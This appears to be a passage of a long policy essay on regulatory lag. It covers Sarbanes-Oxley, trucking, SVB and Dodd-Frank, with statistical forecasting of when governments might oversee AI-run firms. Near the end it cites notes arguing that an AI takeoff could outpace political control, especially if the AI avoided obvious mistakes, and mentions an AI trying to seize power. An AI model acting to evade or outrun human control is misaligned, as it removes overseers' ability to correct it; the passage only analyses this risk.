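Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden its debts in partnerships, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The House passed a bill on corporate accounting in April 2002. The Senate followed in July, after the telephone company WorldCom admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

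The Act created a board to oversee auditors and imposed four rules on how companies govern themselves. Only independent directors could sit on the committee that deals with the auditor. Auditors could no longer sell most consulting services to companies they audited. Companies could not lend money to their executives, and top executives had to certify the accounts personally.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) argued that most of these rules were old ideas that Enron's failure made it possible to pass. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had tried to ban auditors from consulting but settled for a weaker rule in November 2000. After Enron, he presented the ban to Congress again, and members who had helped the accounting firms resist him dropped their opposition. Of the 63 witnesses at the hearings, only five mentioned any data on whether consulting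 harmed audits.

Such data existed, and Romano reviewed it.

| Rule | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent audit committees | 16 | 10 found no improvement, 5 found one, 1 had mixed results |
| Ban on consulting by auditors | 25 | 16 found no harm to audits (one of them only for the largest auditors), 3 found a benefit, 6 found harm in at least some tests |
| Ban on loans to executives | 1 | Loans modestly increased executives' shareholdings |

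She considered three of the five favorable studies of audit committees too flawed to rely on. The best-known study that found harm from consulting did not hold up when other researchers refined its methods.

This is good evidence that the rules would do little for the average company's accounts, but weaker evidence about rare, enormous frauds, which few companies in such samples commit. Romano also claimed that many of the reforms had little or nothing to do with Enron's failure. This is fair for audit committees, since Enron already had one of outside directors, led by an accounting professor, though at least one member also had a consulting contract with the company. The claim is less convincing for the ban on consulting by auditors. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen had a strong reason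 to keep its client happy.

The Act's costs fell most heavily on small companies. In one survey that Romano cites, companies with over $5 billion in revenue expected to spend $2.9 million on outside help to meet the rules on internal controls. Those with under $25 million expected to spend $222,200, about 15 times as much relative to revenue. But only ten small companies answered. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that the Act was unevenly drafted but seemed to have improved corporate governance, and that nobody yet had conclusive data on whether some provisions cost more than they were worth.

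Even if Brown was right, the Act was little help in the next crisis. The chief executives of Lehman Brothers and AIG certified their companies' accounts each year, as the Act required. In 2008 Lehman failed and AIG needed a rescue, mainly because of their borrowing and the mortgage risks they had taken.

### Trucks under railroad rules

The United States had more than a million registered trucks by 1920. The Supreme Court ruled in 1925 that a state could not keep interstate bus and truck lines off its roads just to limit competition, which left a gap like the one *Wabash* had left for railroads. Congress filled it with the Motor Carrier Act of August 1935, which put the Interstate Commerce Commission in charge of regulating these lines rather than creating a new agency. The commission already had experienced staff and, since 1906, the power to issue binding orders.

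The Commission also had controls made for railroads. A new trucking company needed a certificate, and to get one it had to show that the public needed its service. It had to publish its rates in advance, and the Commission could set minimum as well as maximum rates. Companies already in business could keep operating if they proved their earlier service. The Act exempted trucks that carried farm produce or their owner's goods.

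Maximum rates had made sense for railroads because most farming towns had only one line, and a second would have been very expensive to build. Trucks used public roads, and a driver could enter the business with a single vehicle. A shipper who disliked one trucker's price could hire another or buy a truck. Limits on entry and minimum rates therefore did more to protect truckers from competition than to protect customers from monopoly.

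The certificates also specified routes. If a company with the right to carry goods from Cleveland to Buffalo bought another firm's right to carry them from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, it might have to send loads from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, well out of the way. After courts ruled in the 1950s that the farm exemption covered dressed poultry, the cost of hauling it fell by about a third, the Department of Agriculture found. Congress removed most of the controls in 1980, after 45 years.

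But the poor fit may have been deliberate. Railroads, which were losing freight to trucks during the Depression, lobbied for the Act, and many established truckers came to support it. The railroad rules gave both groups what they wanted. The Act's safety provisions, which covered drivers' hours and equipment, addressed a real danger from trucks, and federal safety regulation of trucks continued after 1980.

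### Silicon Valley Bank and the rules of 2008

In 2008 American banks lost heavily on risky mortgages and had too little capital to absorb the losses. Regulators then required banks to hold more capital, especially against assets whose borrowers might default. Large banks also had to hold assets they could sell quickly and take yearly stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Supporters and critics agree that the Dodd-Frank Act focused on the problems of 2008. The Roosevelt Institute's *Doomed to Repeat* (2017), which defends the Act, describes its reforms as a response to the immediate problems the crisis exposed. A law review article, *Dodd-Frank* (2013), calls the Act more a reaction to the last crisis than a repair of fundamental flaws in regulation.

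Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, failed for different reasons. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4%. By the end of 2022, SVB had lost about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital, which was about $16 billion.

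On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a larger bank, had failed after customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days. More than 90% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to hurry, and they could move their money online. Signature Bank failed on 12 March and First Republic on 1 May.

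SVB had not yet had to take a stress test, and one would probably not have exposed the problem. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 was a severe recession with interest rates near zero, in which SVB's bonds would have gained value.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control basic risks. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had been slow to make it fix those they knew about. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. The review also blamed a loosening that began in 2018, when Congress raised the threshold at which the strictest rules automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. SVB, whose chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 for a higher threshold, had $209 billion. The Federal Reserve then relaxed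 its own rules for banks of this size, and supervisors became less assertive.

Under the older rules, from the early 2010s, SVB would have had to hold more assets it could sell quickly. The review estimated that the bank would have been 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which might have forced it to act sooner. Loosening the rules therefore made the failure more likely. But even the older rules ignored losses on bonds that a bank meant to keep, which were by far SVB's largest losses. Rising interest rates had ruined many American savings banks in the early 1980s, but the crisis of 2008 had drawn regulators' attention away from that risk.

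### Should crisis laws expire?

In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano describes a pattern in major American financial laws. Congress acts in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong. It adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem poorly, and checks and balances then make them hard to correct. One of her examples is the Future Trading Act of 1921, the first federal law on commodity futures. Farm prices had collapsed after the First World War, and farm groups blamed speculators. Romano argues that speculation was making grain prices more accurate and that the farmers' real problem was too much grain, so the Act did nothing to end their troubles.

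The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes a proposal to give such laws expiry dates, so that regulators get a second chance once the crisis has passed. Both the law and the regulations issued under it would expire, and there would be a compulsory review of how they had worked. Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, quotes a similar proposal by the law professors Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein. Normally a law's opponents need a majority to repeal it, but when a law is about to expire, its supporters need a majority to keep it. In the 1920s, Congress twice extended the Federal Radio Commission's temporary mandate before making it indefinite, but in that case the industry wanted to be regulated.

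*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) defends laws made in crises. It describes investors as a "latent group", people who share an interest but are too scattered to organize. Suppose a practice costs a million investors $200 each and earns ten firms $20 million each. Each firm can justify spending $1 million on lobbying, while no investor would spend much to save $200. After a crash, investors are for a while angry enough to reward politicians who take their side. If Congress waited for calmer times to write a better law, it might never pass one.

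For the same reason, Coffee objects to giving laws expiry dates, which would bring them up for renewal after most investors had stopped paying attention and the industry was again the best-organized group. In June 2017, almost seven years after Dodd-Frank became law, the House voted to repeal much of it, but the bill died in the Senate. If Dodd-Frank had been due to expire after seven years, its supporters would have needed that same House to renew it.

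Even without an expiry date, a strict law tends to weaken. Regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover, while the industry keeps lobbying over rules, budgets and exemptions. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". Sarbanes-Oxley followed it. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement that small companies have their internal controls audited by an outside firm, and Congress permanently exempted those companies in 2010. In 2012, Congress also exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. It loosened Dodd-Frank's rules for banks in 2018, eight years after passing the law.

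Romano and Coffee also explain slow rulemaking differently. Four years after Dodd-Frank, regulators had yet to propose nearly a quarter of its 398 required rules. In The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano blames the conditions in which Congress wrote the law, not the banks' lobbying. Based on Coffee's cycle, we would expect lobbying to matter. The two explanations are compatible, since a hastily written law leaves more for lobbyists to fight over.

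The later exemptions suggest that crisis laws are easier to revise than Romano fears, at least for companies that lobby. The exemption for small companies fitted her evidence on costs, but the exemption for banks helped to weaken supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. The compulsory review is the more useful half of her remedy, and Congress could adopt it without the expiry date. Industry could then not end a law simply by blocking a vote to renew it, although Congress could still ignore the review's findings.

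### Leaving new technology to the courts

Congress could also avoid writing special laws for most new technologies. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article by Dickinson, argues that courts should usually apply general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud, as disputes arise. Dickinson uses elevators as an example. Nineteenth-century judges asked whether an owner had taken reasonable care, as they would for any other hazard. Legislatures added detailed rules, some of them odd. Minnesota required licensed elevator operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from the job before seven in the morning.

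His stronger example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. As computers spread, prosecutors and employers could read the law as making it a crime for an employee to break an office computer policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who searched a license-plate database for personal reasons.

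Dickinson thinks existing law can handle AI too. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, defamation law already allows a claim against a company that designed the chatbot carelessly or left a known falsehood in place. He admits self-driving vehicles are harder, because a crash may have no identifiable human error behind it. But courts could presume carelessness unless the company proves otherwise, or hold the company liable without proof of fault.

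His historical evidence is mixed. Elevator statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, so we can't credit the courts alone with making elevators safe. The computer law shows how badly a statute can age, but the Supreme Court also took 25 years to narrow the 1996 version.

The strongest objection is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, and some harm is too great for the company to pay for. The economist Steven Shavell made the second point in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500,000. It would not spend $2 million to remove the risk, although the public would gain far more. Deaths make the problem worse because no payment can reverse them. Thalidomide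 caused severe birth defects in countries where patients could sue its makers, while in the United States an official kept it off the market.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that slow courts may be better than laws that lock in mistakes. They would still allow narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that affect a whole system. These statutes would expire unless Congress renewed them, and would take effect only once the agency had the expertise to enforce them. The expertise requirement avoids empty paperwork, but it lets a legislature delay a law indefinitely by not funding the experts.

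## Whether response times have shortened since the nineteenth century

The median regulatory lag in the four newest of the ten cases is less than half as long as in the six older ones, but the difference disappears under other reasonable start dates. It also depends on using the European Union's response for three industries that the United States has not brought under general federal oversight. Officials may notice new technologies earlier than they used to, but there is little sign that legislatures pass laws any faster.

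### The ten cases side by side

The lags below are in years, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last three rows use EU dates because the United States has no date for effective powers in those industries.

| Case | Wide use | Official notice | Enactment | Effective powers | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1855 | 1867 | Feb 1887 | Jun 1906 | 12 | 20 | 19.4 | 51 |
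| Trusts | 1880 | 1888 | Jul 1890 | Mar 1904 | 8 | 2 | 13.7 | 24 |
| Securities | 1910 | Mar 1911 | May 1933 | Jul 1933 | 1 | 22 | 0.2 | 23 |
| Cars | 1913 | Dec 1924 | Sep 1966 | 1968 | 11 | 42 | 2 | 55 |
| Aviation | Oct 1920 | Dec 1921 | May 1926 | Dec 1926 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Radio | Mar 1922 | Apr 1922 | Feb 1927 | Apr 1927 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Swaps | 1987 | May 1994 | Jul 2010 | Mar 2013 | 7 | 16 | 2.7 | 26 |
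| Platforms (EU) | Aug 2008 | Feb 2009 | Oct 2022 | Aug 2023 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Crypto exchanges (EU) | Late 2017 | Dec 2013 | May 2023 | Dec 2024 | −4 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Generative AI (EU) | Nov 2022 | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2026 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The next table divides the cases by whether wide use began before or after 1950. The three median lags do not add up to the median total because each median may come from a different case.

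| Lag | Median, all ten | Range | Median, six older cases | Median, four newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 | −4 to 12 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| Decision | 11.6 | 2 to 42 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Implementation | 1.8 | 0.2 to 19.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Total | 19 | 3.7 to 55 | 23.5 | 11 |

The biggest change is in recognition. The median decision lag fell by less than a year, and the median implementation lag grew slightly.

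Ten cases are too few to rule out chance. They can be split into groups of six and four in 210 ways. If we rank the totals from shortest to longest, the ranks in the group of four add up to no more than those of the four newer cases in 50 of those splits, or 24%. For recognition lags the figure is 12 splits, or 6%, so that trend is less likely to be a coincidence.

The results also depend on how we group the cases. Cars came into wide use in 1913, but Congress regulated their design in 1966, so grouping the cases by year of enactment puts cars among the newer ones. The median total then falls only from 23 years to 15, while the median decision lag rises from 4.8 years to 13.7.

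### Start dates and unfinished cases

The apparent improvements in total lag and in recognition both disappear if we start counting as late as is reasonable for the older cases and as early as is reasonable for the newer ones. Among the older cases, aviation then has no lag, the count for cars starts in 1920 and the count for securities starts in 1919. Among the newer ones, the count starts in 1981 for swaps, the mid-1990s for internet platforms and 2010 for crypto exchanges. The median total lag becomes 19 years for the older cases and about 21 for the newer ones.

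Changing the start date can't affect the decision and implementation lags, which begin later, but the decision lag does depend on the date of official notice. If we date notice of unsafe car design to the House hearings of 1956, the older cases' median decision lag drops from 12.4 years to 7.4, well below the newer cases' median.

Using the EU for the last three rows also affects the comparison. The American lag has reached 18 years for platforms, nine for crypto exchanges and four for generative AI. None of the three has ended, so these figures are minimums (statisticians call such data right-censored). With American figures, the median for the four newer cases is at least 13.5 years, and for now it grows by a year each year Congress does not act.

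Right-censoring makes recent governments look quick, even in a table of only completed cases, because slow responses to recent industries haven't finished yet. An industry that took off in 2017 can have a completed lag of at most nine years by the end of 2026. If regulating a technology that spread in 1987 took as long as regulating cars did, the lag would not end until 2042.

Famous cases distort the comparison in the other direction. Historians write about the railroads because the fight over them was long and bitter, and about securities because of the crash. They write less about technologies that legislatures regulated early and easily, so the older cases probably exaggerate how slow governments used to be. The list also includes no industry that became widespread between 1923 and 1986, so it misses the years around 1970, when Congress created federal agencies for the environment, workplace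 safety and consumer products.

### Early proposals are nothing new

The median time from wide use to the first proposal for a national law was about five and a half years in the six older cases and about five in the newer ones, counting proposals for EU law in the last three. The times vary greatly within both groups. Broadcasters and officials asked Congress for a stronger radio law within a month of wide use, while the European Commission took 12 years to propose the Digital Services Act. Of the ten laws, only the AI Act was proposed before wide use.

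Governments regulated the electric telegraph early, but most lists of slow regulation leave it out. Samuel Morse demonstrated a working line in 1844. Parinandi (2023), in *What Happens When the States Regulate First?*, traces the state laws that followed, building on earlier work by the economic historian Tomas Nonnenmacher. New Jersey and New York passed the first ones in 1845. Nine more states gave telegraph companies a right of way for their lines in 1847, and California adopted all five main types of rule in 1850, the year it became a state.

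Two of the five types of telegraph law helped the companies by protecting their equipment and letting them build. The other three restricted operators. In 1847, states began to penalize operators for disclosing messages and to regulate the order in which they sent them. Rules on which messages operators had to accept followed in 1848. The first limits on operators therefore came three years after Morse's demonstration, well before most Americans could send a telegram. The EU took more than three years to gain effective powers over generative AI.

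State legislatures did this with almost no staff. A typical one employed a clerk or two, a doorkeeper and a sergeant-at-arms, so the speed can't have come from the professional support that modern legislatures have.

But Parinandi counted laws, not enforcement, and state rules were poorly suited to messages that crossed state borders. Congress did not put telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission until 1910. The table could therefore list the telegraph as one of the fastest cases, based on state laws, or as the slowest, based on the 66 years between the demonstration and federal regulation.

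### How fast laws pass

Studies of state legislation offer much larger samples, which include ordinary laws as well as famous ones. But they usually measure how long a law takes to spread from the first state to others, which leaves out the time before the first state acted.

Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) collects adoption dates for 88 programs, from highway departments to civil rights laws, that had each passed in at least twenty states before 1965. The table shows the average number of years they took to spread.

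| Period | From first adoption to last | From first adoption to twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1899 | 52.3 | 22.9 |
| 1900–1929 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| 1930–1966 | 25.6 | 18.4 |

The first column suggests that laws came to spread twice as fast, but Walker warned that part of the difference was an artifact. Some states had not yet adopted the newer programs (another case of right-censoring), and their eventual adoptions would lengthen the average.

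The second column is more reliable, and it shows a drop of only four and a half years. The true drop may be even smaller, because a program that began in 1950 could enter the sample only if it reached twenty states within 15 years, so slow programs from the later period are missing.

Walker concluded that the pioneering states had been about as quick early in the twentieth century as they were in the 1960s. The slower states had sped up, partly because of federal grants and partly because state officials had formed professional associations where they shared ideas. Some copying was so literal that ten states reproduced two serious typographical errors from a California trade law of 1931. States did not always intend to use the laws they copied. Oklahoma created a civil rights commission as other states had done, then gave it $2,500. Walker still counted that as an adoption, though an agency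 with so little money could hardly have had effective powers.

More recent data show that states have again become faster at adopting policies, though at the latest rate most would still not adopt a given policy within ten years. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. The chance that a state without a policy would adopt it in a given year rose from about 3% in the early decades to 5% in the most recent one. If those chances stayed constant, 26% of states would adopt a policy within ten years at the old rate and 40% at the new one.

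The researchers also made a comparison limited to policies they could follow for at least ten years, which removes much of the censoring that affected Walker's figures. More policies now reach between 11 and 20 states in their first decade, but no more than before get past 20.

Party control probably explains much of that limit, because a new law can now spread quickly through the states one party controls and then stop. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether its neighbors had. Since 2000, it has been whether states governed by the same party have adopted it. In the two years after Medicaid started in 1966, 37 states joined the health program, and their timing was unrelated to how they voted. When the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of expanding Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, Republican states held back, even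 though a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

The same polarization has made it harder for Congress to pass anything. Congress enacted about 900 public laws in 1947–48 and fewer than 300 in 2023–24. The count exaggerates the decline because laws have become longer and often combine several bills, as when Congress put the swaps law of 2000 into a spending bill. The political scientist Sarah Binder uses a better measure, the share of prominent issues that Congress leaves unresolved. She put it at about three quarters for 2011–12, among the highest levels in her series, which begins in 1947.

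The ten cases do not clearly show the effects of gridlock. Congress spent 13 years on railroad bills in the nineteenth century, and after AIG's rescue in 2008 it passed a law in half the time it had taken after the crash of 1929. But a bill that never passes has no date of enactment, so the worst effects of gridlock appear only as missing American entries for platforms and crypto exchanges. The completed cases give no good reason to think that laws pass sooner than they used to, and Congress may have become slower.

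### From statute to binding rule

The very long delays between enacting a law and putting it into practice ended early in the twentieth century. Regulation became effective 19 years after enactment for railroads and 14 years after for trusts, because so much depended on the courts. In the eight cases with later laws, a public body had effective powers within three years of enactment, except over swaps on single securities.

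But among those eight, the newer laws have taken longer. The aviation, radio and securities laws of 1926 to 1933 gave regulators effective powers within seven months, while the five laws since 1966 took 10 to 32 months. Modern agencies usually have to write detailed rules first, and the EU gives companies time to prepare. The pattern is suggestive but fragile. For example, if we count aviation to July 1927, its implementation lag becomes longer than the lag for platforms.

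Many law professors believe that rulemaking has "ossified" since the mid-1970s, as judges, presidents and Congress added requirements that agencies must meet before issuing a rule. The carmakers' victories over federal safety standards are a well-known example. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked for this effect at the Department of the Interior, which regulates matters ranging from mining to endangered species. They matched 2,792 rules proposed from 1950 to 1990 with their final versions. The department issued over 50% more rules a year after 1975 than it had from 1955 to 1975, and the researchers concluded that it still finished them fairly quickly.

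The trend varied among the department's agencies. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170%, helped by the Endangered Species Act of 1973, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 36% fewer final rules. Much of the variation may therefore reflect what Congress asked each agency to do.

Other studies also found little sign of ossification. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 environmental rules in which White House review had almost no connection with how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification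 in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) found, in a survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, that state agencies also issue numerous rules.

In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce rejected the 2012 findings. He pointed to the many specialists who know particular agencies well and consider ossification a serious problem. Their experience deserves some weight, because a count of published proposals misses any rule that an agency gave up on before publishing it, and gives a change to a park's fishing season the same weight as a costly safety standard. The studies make a general slowdown after 1975 unlikely, but they can't exclude one for the most expensive and disputed rules, the kind that new industries tend to fight.

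None of this measures the wait before an agency publishes its first draft of a rule. Haeder and Yackee measured that wait in *Handmaidens of the legislature?* for 348 statutes that gave the Interior Department new authority to make rules between 1950 and 1987. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts a statute as "still waiting" until a draft appears or the data end, so researchers can include unfinished cases without guessing how long they will last.

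The wording of the statute made a large difference. When Congress wrote that the department "shall" or "must" issue a rule, about half of the statutes led to a draft within a year and 60% within four years. When Congress wrote only that it "may", which was four times as common, fewer than 20% led to a draft within two years and about a quarter within four. Many of these permissive statutes never led to a rule. Yackee and Yackee (2016) likewise found that federal agencies issued binding rules under only a minority of their authorizations.

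In their Regulatory Review summary of the research, *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020), Haeder and Yackee add that agencies respond sooner if Congress holds hearings before passing the law or sets a deadline. Regulators can still miss deadlines, though, and they missed many under the Dodd-Frank Act. The studies of federal rulemaking start no earlier than 1950, so we can't use them to tell whether a typical agency now acts faster than one did in the nineteenth century.

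## Forecasting oversight of AI-run organizations from past lags

The ten completed lags range from under four years for generative AI to 55 years for cars, with a median of 19. They give a rough forecast of how long public bodies will take to gain power over AI-run organizations, if those organizations resemble the past cases. The forecast is very wide and depends heavily on which past cases are chosen. The lag for AI-run organizations has not begun, because AI does not yet run a large share of the firms in any industry.

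### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team of teachers and academics writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later (Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*).

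The members had taken an inside view, working from the details of their own project. The expert gave them an outside view, based on what had happened to other projects. Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure, which Flyvbjerg describes in three steps: find a class of similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution.

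Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had proposed a longer version in *Intuitive Prediction*. After choosing a class and finding its distribution, the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, judges how predictable the outcomes are, and moves the estimate toward the class average. The less predictable the outcomes, the further the estimate should move. Suppose a lawyer expects oversight of AI-run firms within three years, while past cases average 19. If she rates predictability at 0.25 on a scale from zero to one, her forecast should be a quarter of the way from 19 years to three, or 15 years.

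Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg later applied the idea to transport projects. Rail projects had cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. In 2004 the British government decided to use reference classes when appraising large transport projects.

The method is harder to apply to regulation. Flyvbjerg could draw on several hundred transport forecasts, and he warns that a reference class must be large enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. Ten laws about very different industries meet neither condition well. He also admits that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. The method mainly corrects planners' optimism, but nobody plans a regulatory lag,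 so a person guessing its length could easily err in either direction.

### One case, many classes

A forecaster has to choose a reference class before counting cases. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a publisher predicting the sales of a new book, who could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but may be too mixed to be useful. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more copies than any of them, or fewer.

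The same difficulty arises with the AI-run freight broker described at the start. It could belong to any group in the table, because it is a new way of organizing a company, a new use of information technology and a transport business.

| Class | Cases | Median total lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | | 19 |
| Finance and company structure | Trusts, securities, swaps, crypto exchanges | 23.5 |
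| Communication and information | Radio, platforms, generative AI | 5.1 |
| Transport | Railroads, cars, aviation | 51 |

The median lag for transport is ten times the median for communication, and we can't tell from the lags alone which group is the right comparison for AI-run organizations.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually raise it against theories that define a probability as a frequency within some class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main theories also have it. For example, someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about a case should shape the belief. Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional. If we take as given that the new case belongs with finance, the chance of a lag under ten years is a clear quantity. But he concedes that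 a forecaster still has to work out which condition to rely on.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the question can sometimes make cases easier to compare. Development costs vary enormously between technologies, for example, but the percentage by which they exceed their budgets may not. For regulation, we could ask how long a law takes to follow the event that triggered it. The lag was 102 days after the *Wabash* ruling, six months after General Motors admitted investigating Ralph Nader, 22 months after AIG's rescue and 43 months after the crash of 1929. But this list leaves out triggers that led to no law, such as the crash of 1987, and a forecaster still can't know when the next trigger will come.

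### The calculation for ten cases

Suppose a forecaster accepts all ten cases as the reference class and knows of no reason to expect the new case's lag to be shorter or longer than theirs. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that every ranking of the eleven lags from shortest to longest is equally likely. The new case therefore has a 1-in-11 chance of taking each place in the ranking.

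With *n* past cases there are *n* + 1 places. One is shorter than every past lag, one is longer than every past lag, and the other *n* − 1 lie in between:

P(shorter than all) = 1 / (*n* + 1)

P(within their range) = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

With ten past cases, the new lag has a 9% chance of being the shortest, an 82% chance of falling within the range of past lags and a 9% chance of being the longest. A past lag's rank also gives the chance that the new lag will be shorter than it.

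| Shorter than | Places | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in the EU, 3.7 years | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Radio, 5.1 years | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Crypto exchanges in the EU, 7 years | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Platforms in the EU, 15 years | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Trusts, 24 years | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Cars, 55 years | 10 of 11 | 91% |

This calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is an advantage with so few cases, but it ignores most of what we know about those cases. If Congress had taken 500 years to regulate cars, the chance of an even longer lag would still come out at 9%.

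### Missing, unfinished and related cases

Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and the selection of the ten cases makes it less plausible. The list includes only industries over which some public body eventually gained effective powers, so it omits those that never came under oversight. The expert in Kahneman's story, by contrast, remembered the teams that gave up as well as the ones that finished. Suppose four more industries had done harm that no public body ever gained the power to check. With 14 cases, the new lag could fall in any of 15 places in the ranking, and five of those would be beyond the lag for cars, the longest completed one. The chance that the new lag would outlast every completed one would rise from 9% to 33%.

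Unfinished cases have a similar effect. If we use American dates for platforms, crypto exchanges and generative AI, three of the ten lags have not ended. Survival analysis can include their lengths so far as minimums, and the median lag is then 24 years, compared with 19 using the EU's dates.

Some of the cases also influenced one another. Congress regulated railroads and trusts within three and a half years of each other, after complaints about many of the same companies. Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department handled both aviation and radio. The European Commission proposed its laws on crypto, platforms and AI within seven months. So the ten cases contain less information than ten independent ones would. If we treat each of these three groups as a single case, we have six cases, and the chance that a new lag falls outside their range rises from 18% to 29%.

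All three problems make the forecast less certain, and the first two also make a long lag more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

### Gwern's notes and the search for precedents

In earlier notes, from June 2013, the essayist Gwern Branwen examined how quickly Western governments respond to new technology. Hobbyists learned in the mid-1960s to make free telephone calls by imitating the network's tones, but Congress did not pass its main computer crime law until the mid-1980s, and serious enforcement began around 1990. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, grew rapidly from 2005, and Congress had still not passed a law on it by the time of the notes. Driverless vehicles first completed a long desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011, though that law settled very little.

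Gwern concluded that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles. Even an AI "takeoff" (a rise from roughly human abilities to far greater ones) that lasted half a decade or more could therefore be too fast for meaningful political control, especially if the AI avoided obvious mistakes.

One reader of these notes added aviation, where the lag appeared to be 17 to 23 years, but doubted that regulation of small drones would take as long because the world now moves faster. Another questioned the comparison because, in their view, the technologies in the notes had never threatened the political system. This reader saw them as areas where the state had slowly extended its control or where established firms wanted barriers against newcomers, so the delays might not show how a government would respond to a real threat.

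That objection is strong against using the notes to predict how a government would treat an AI trying to seize power, but it is weaker for AI-run firms, which would probably look like ordinary competitors at first.

The notes also contain evidence against their own conclusion. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Five weeks later, on 10 June, the SEC published rules for halting trade in individual shares. It could act that quickly because it already had authority over the exchanges. Gwern's cases support a lag of years for new legislation, but a government that already has the necessary powers can act much sooner. The forecast that serious regulation of high-frequency trading was still years away held up reasonably well, since the EU rules pending in 2013 did not apply until January 2018.

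Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched much more systematically, but they were looking for existing American agencies that could serve as models for an AI regulator. They scored federal agencies on the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, fines against large companies, and how often their rules mention assessing risk and uncertainty. They also tried to measure attention to rare disasters but discarded the results as invalid.

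The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with almost twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. Interviews with five experts gave some support to the researchers' measures, but the measures are rough. For example, the researchers measured restrictions by counting words such as "shall" and "must", and the figures on fines understate the power of the FDA, which usually stops companies from selling a dangerous product instead of fining them.

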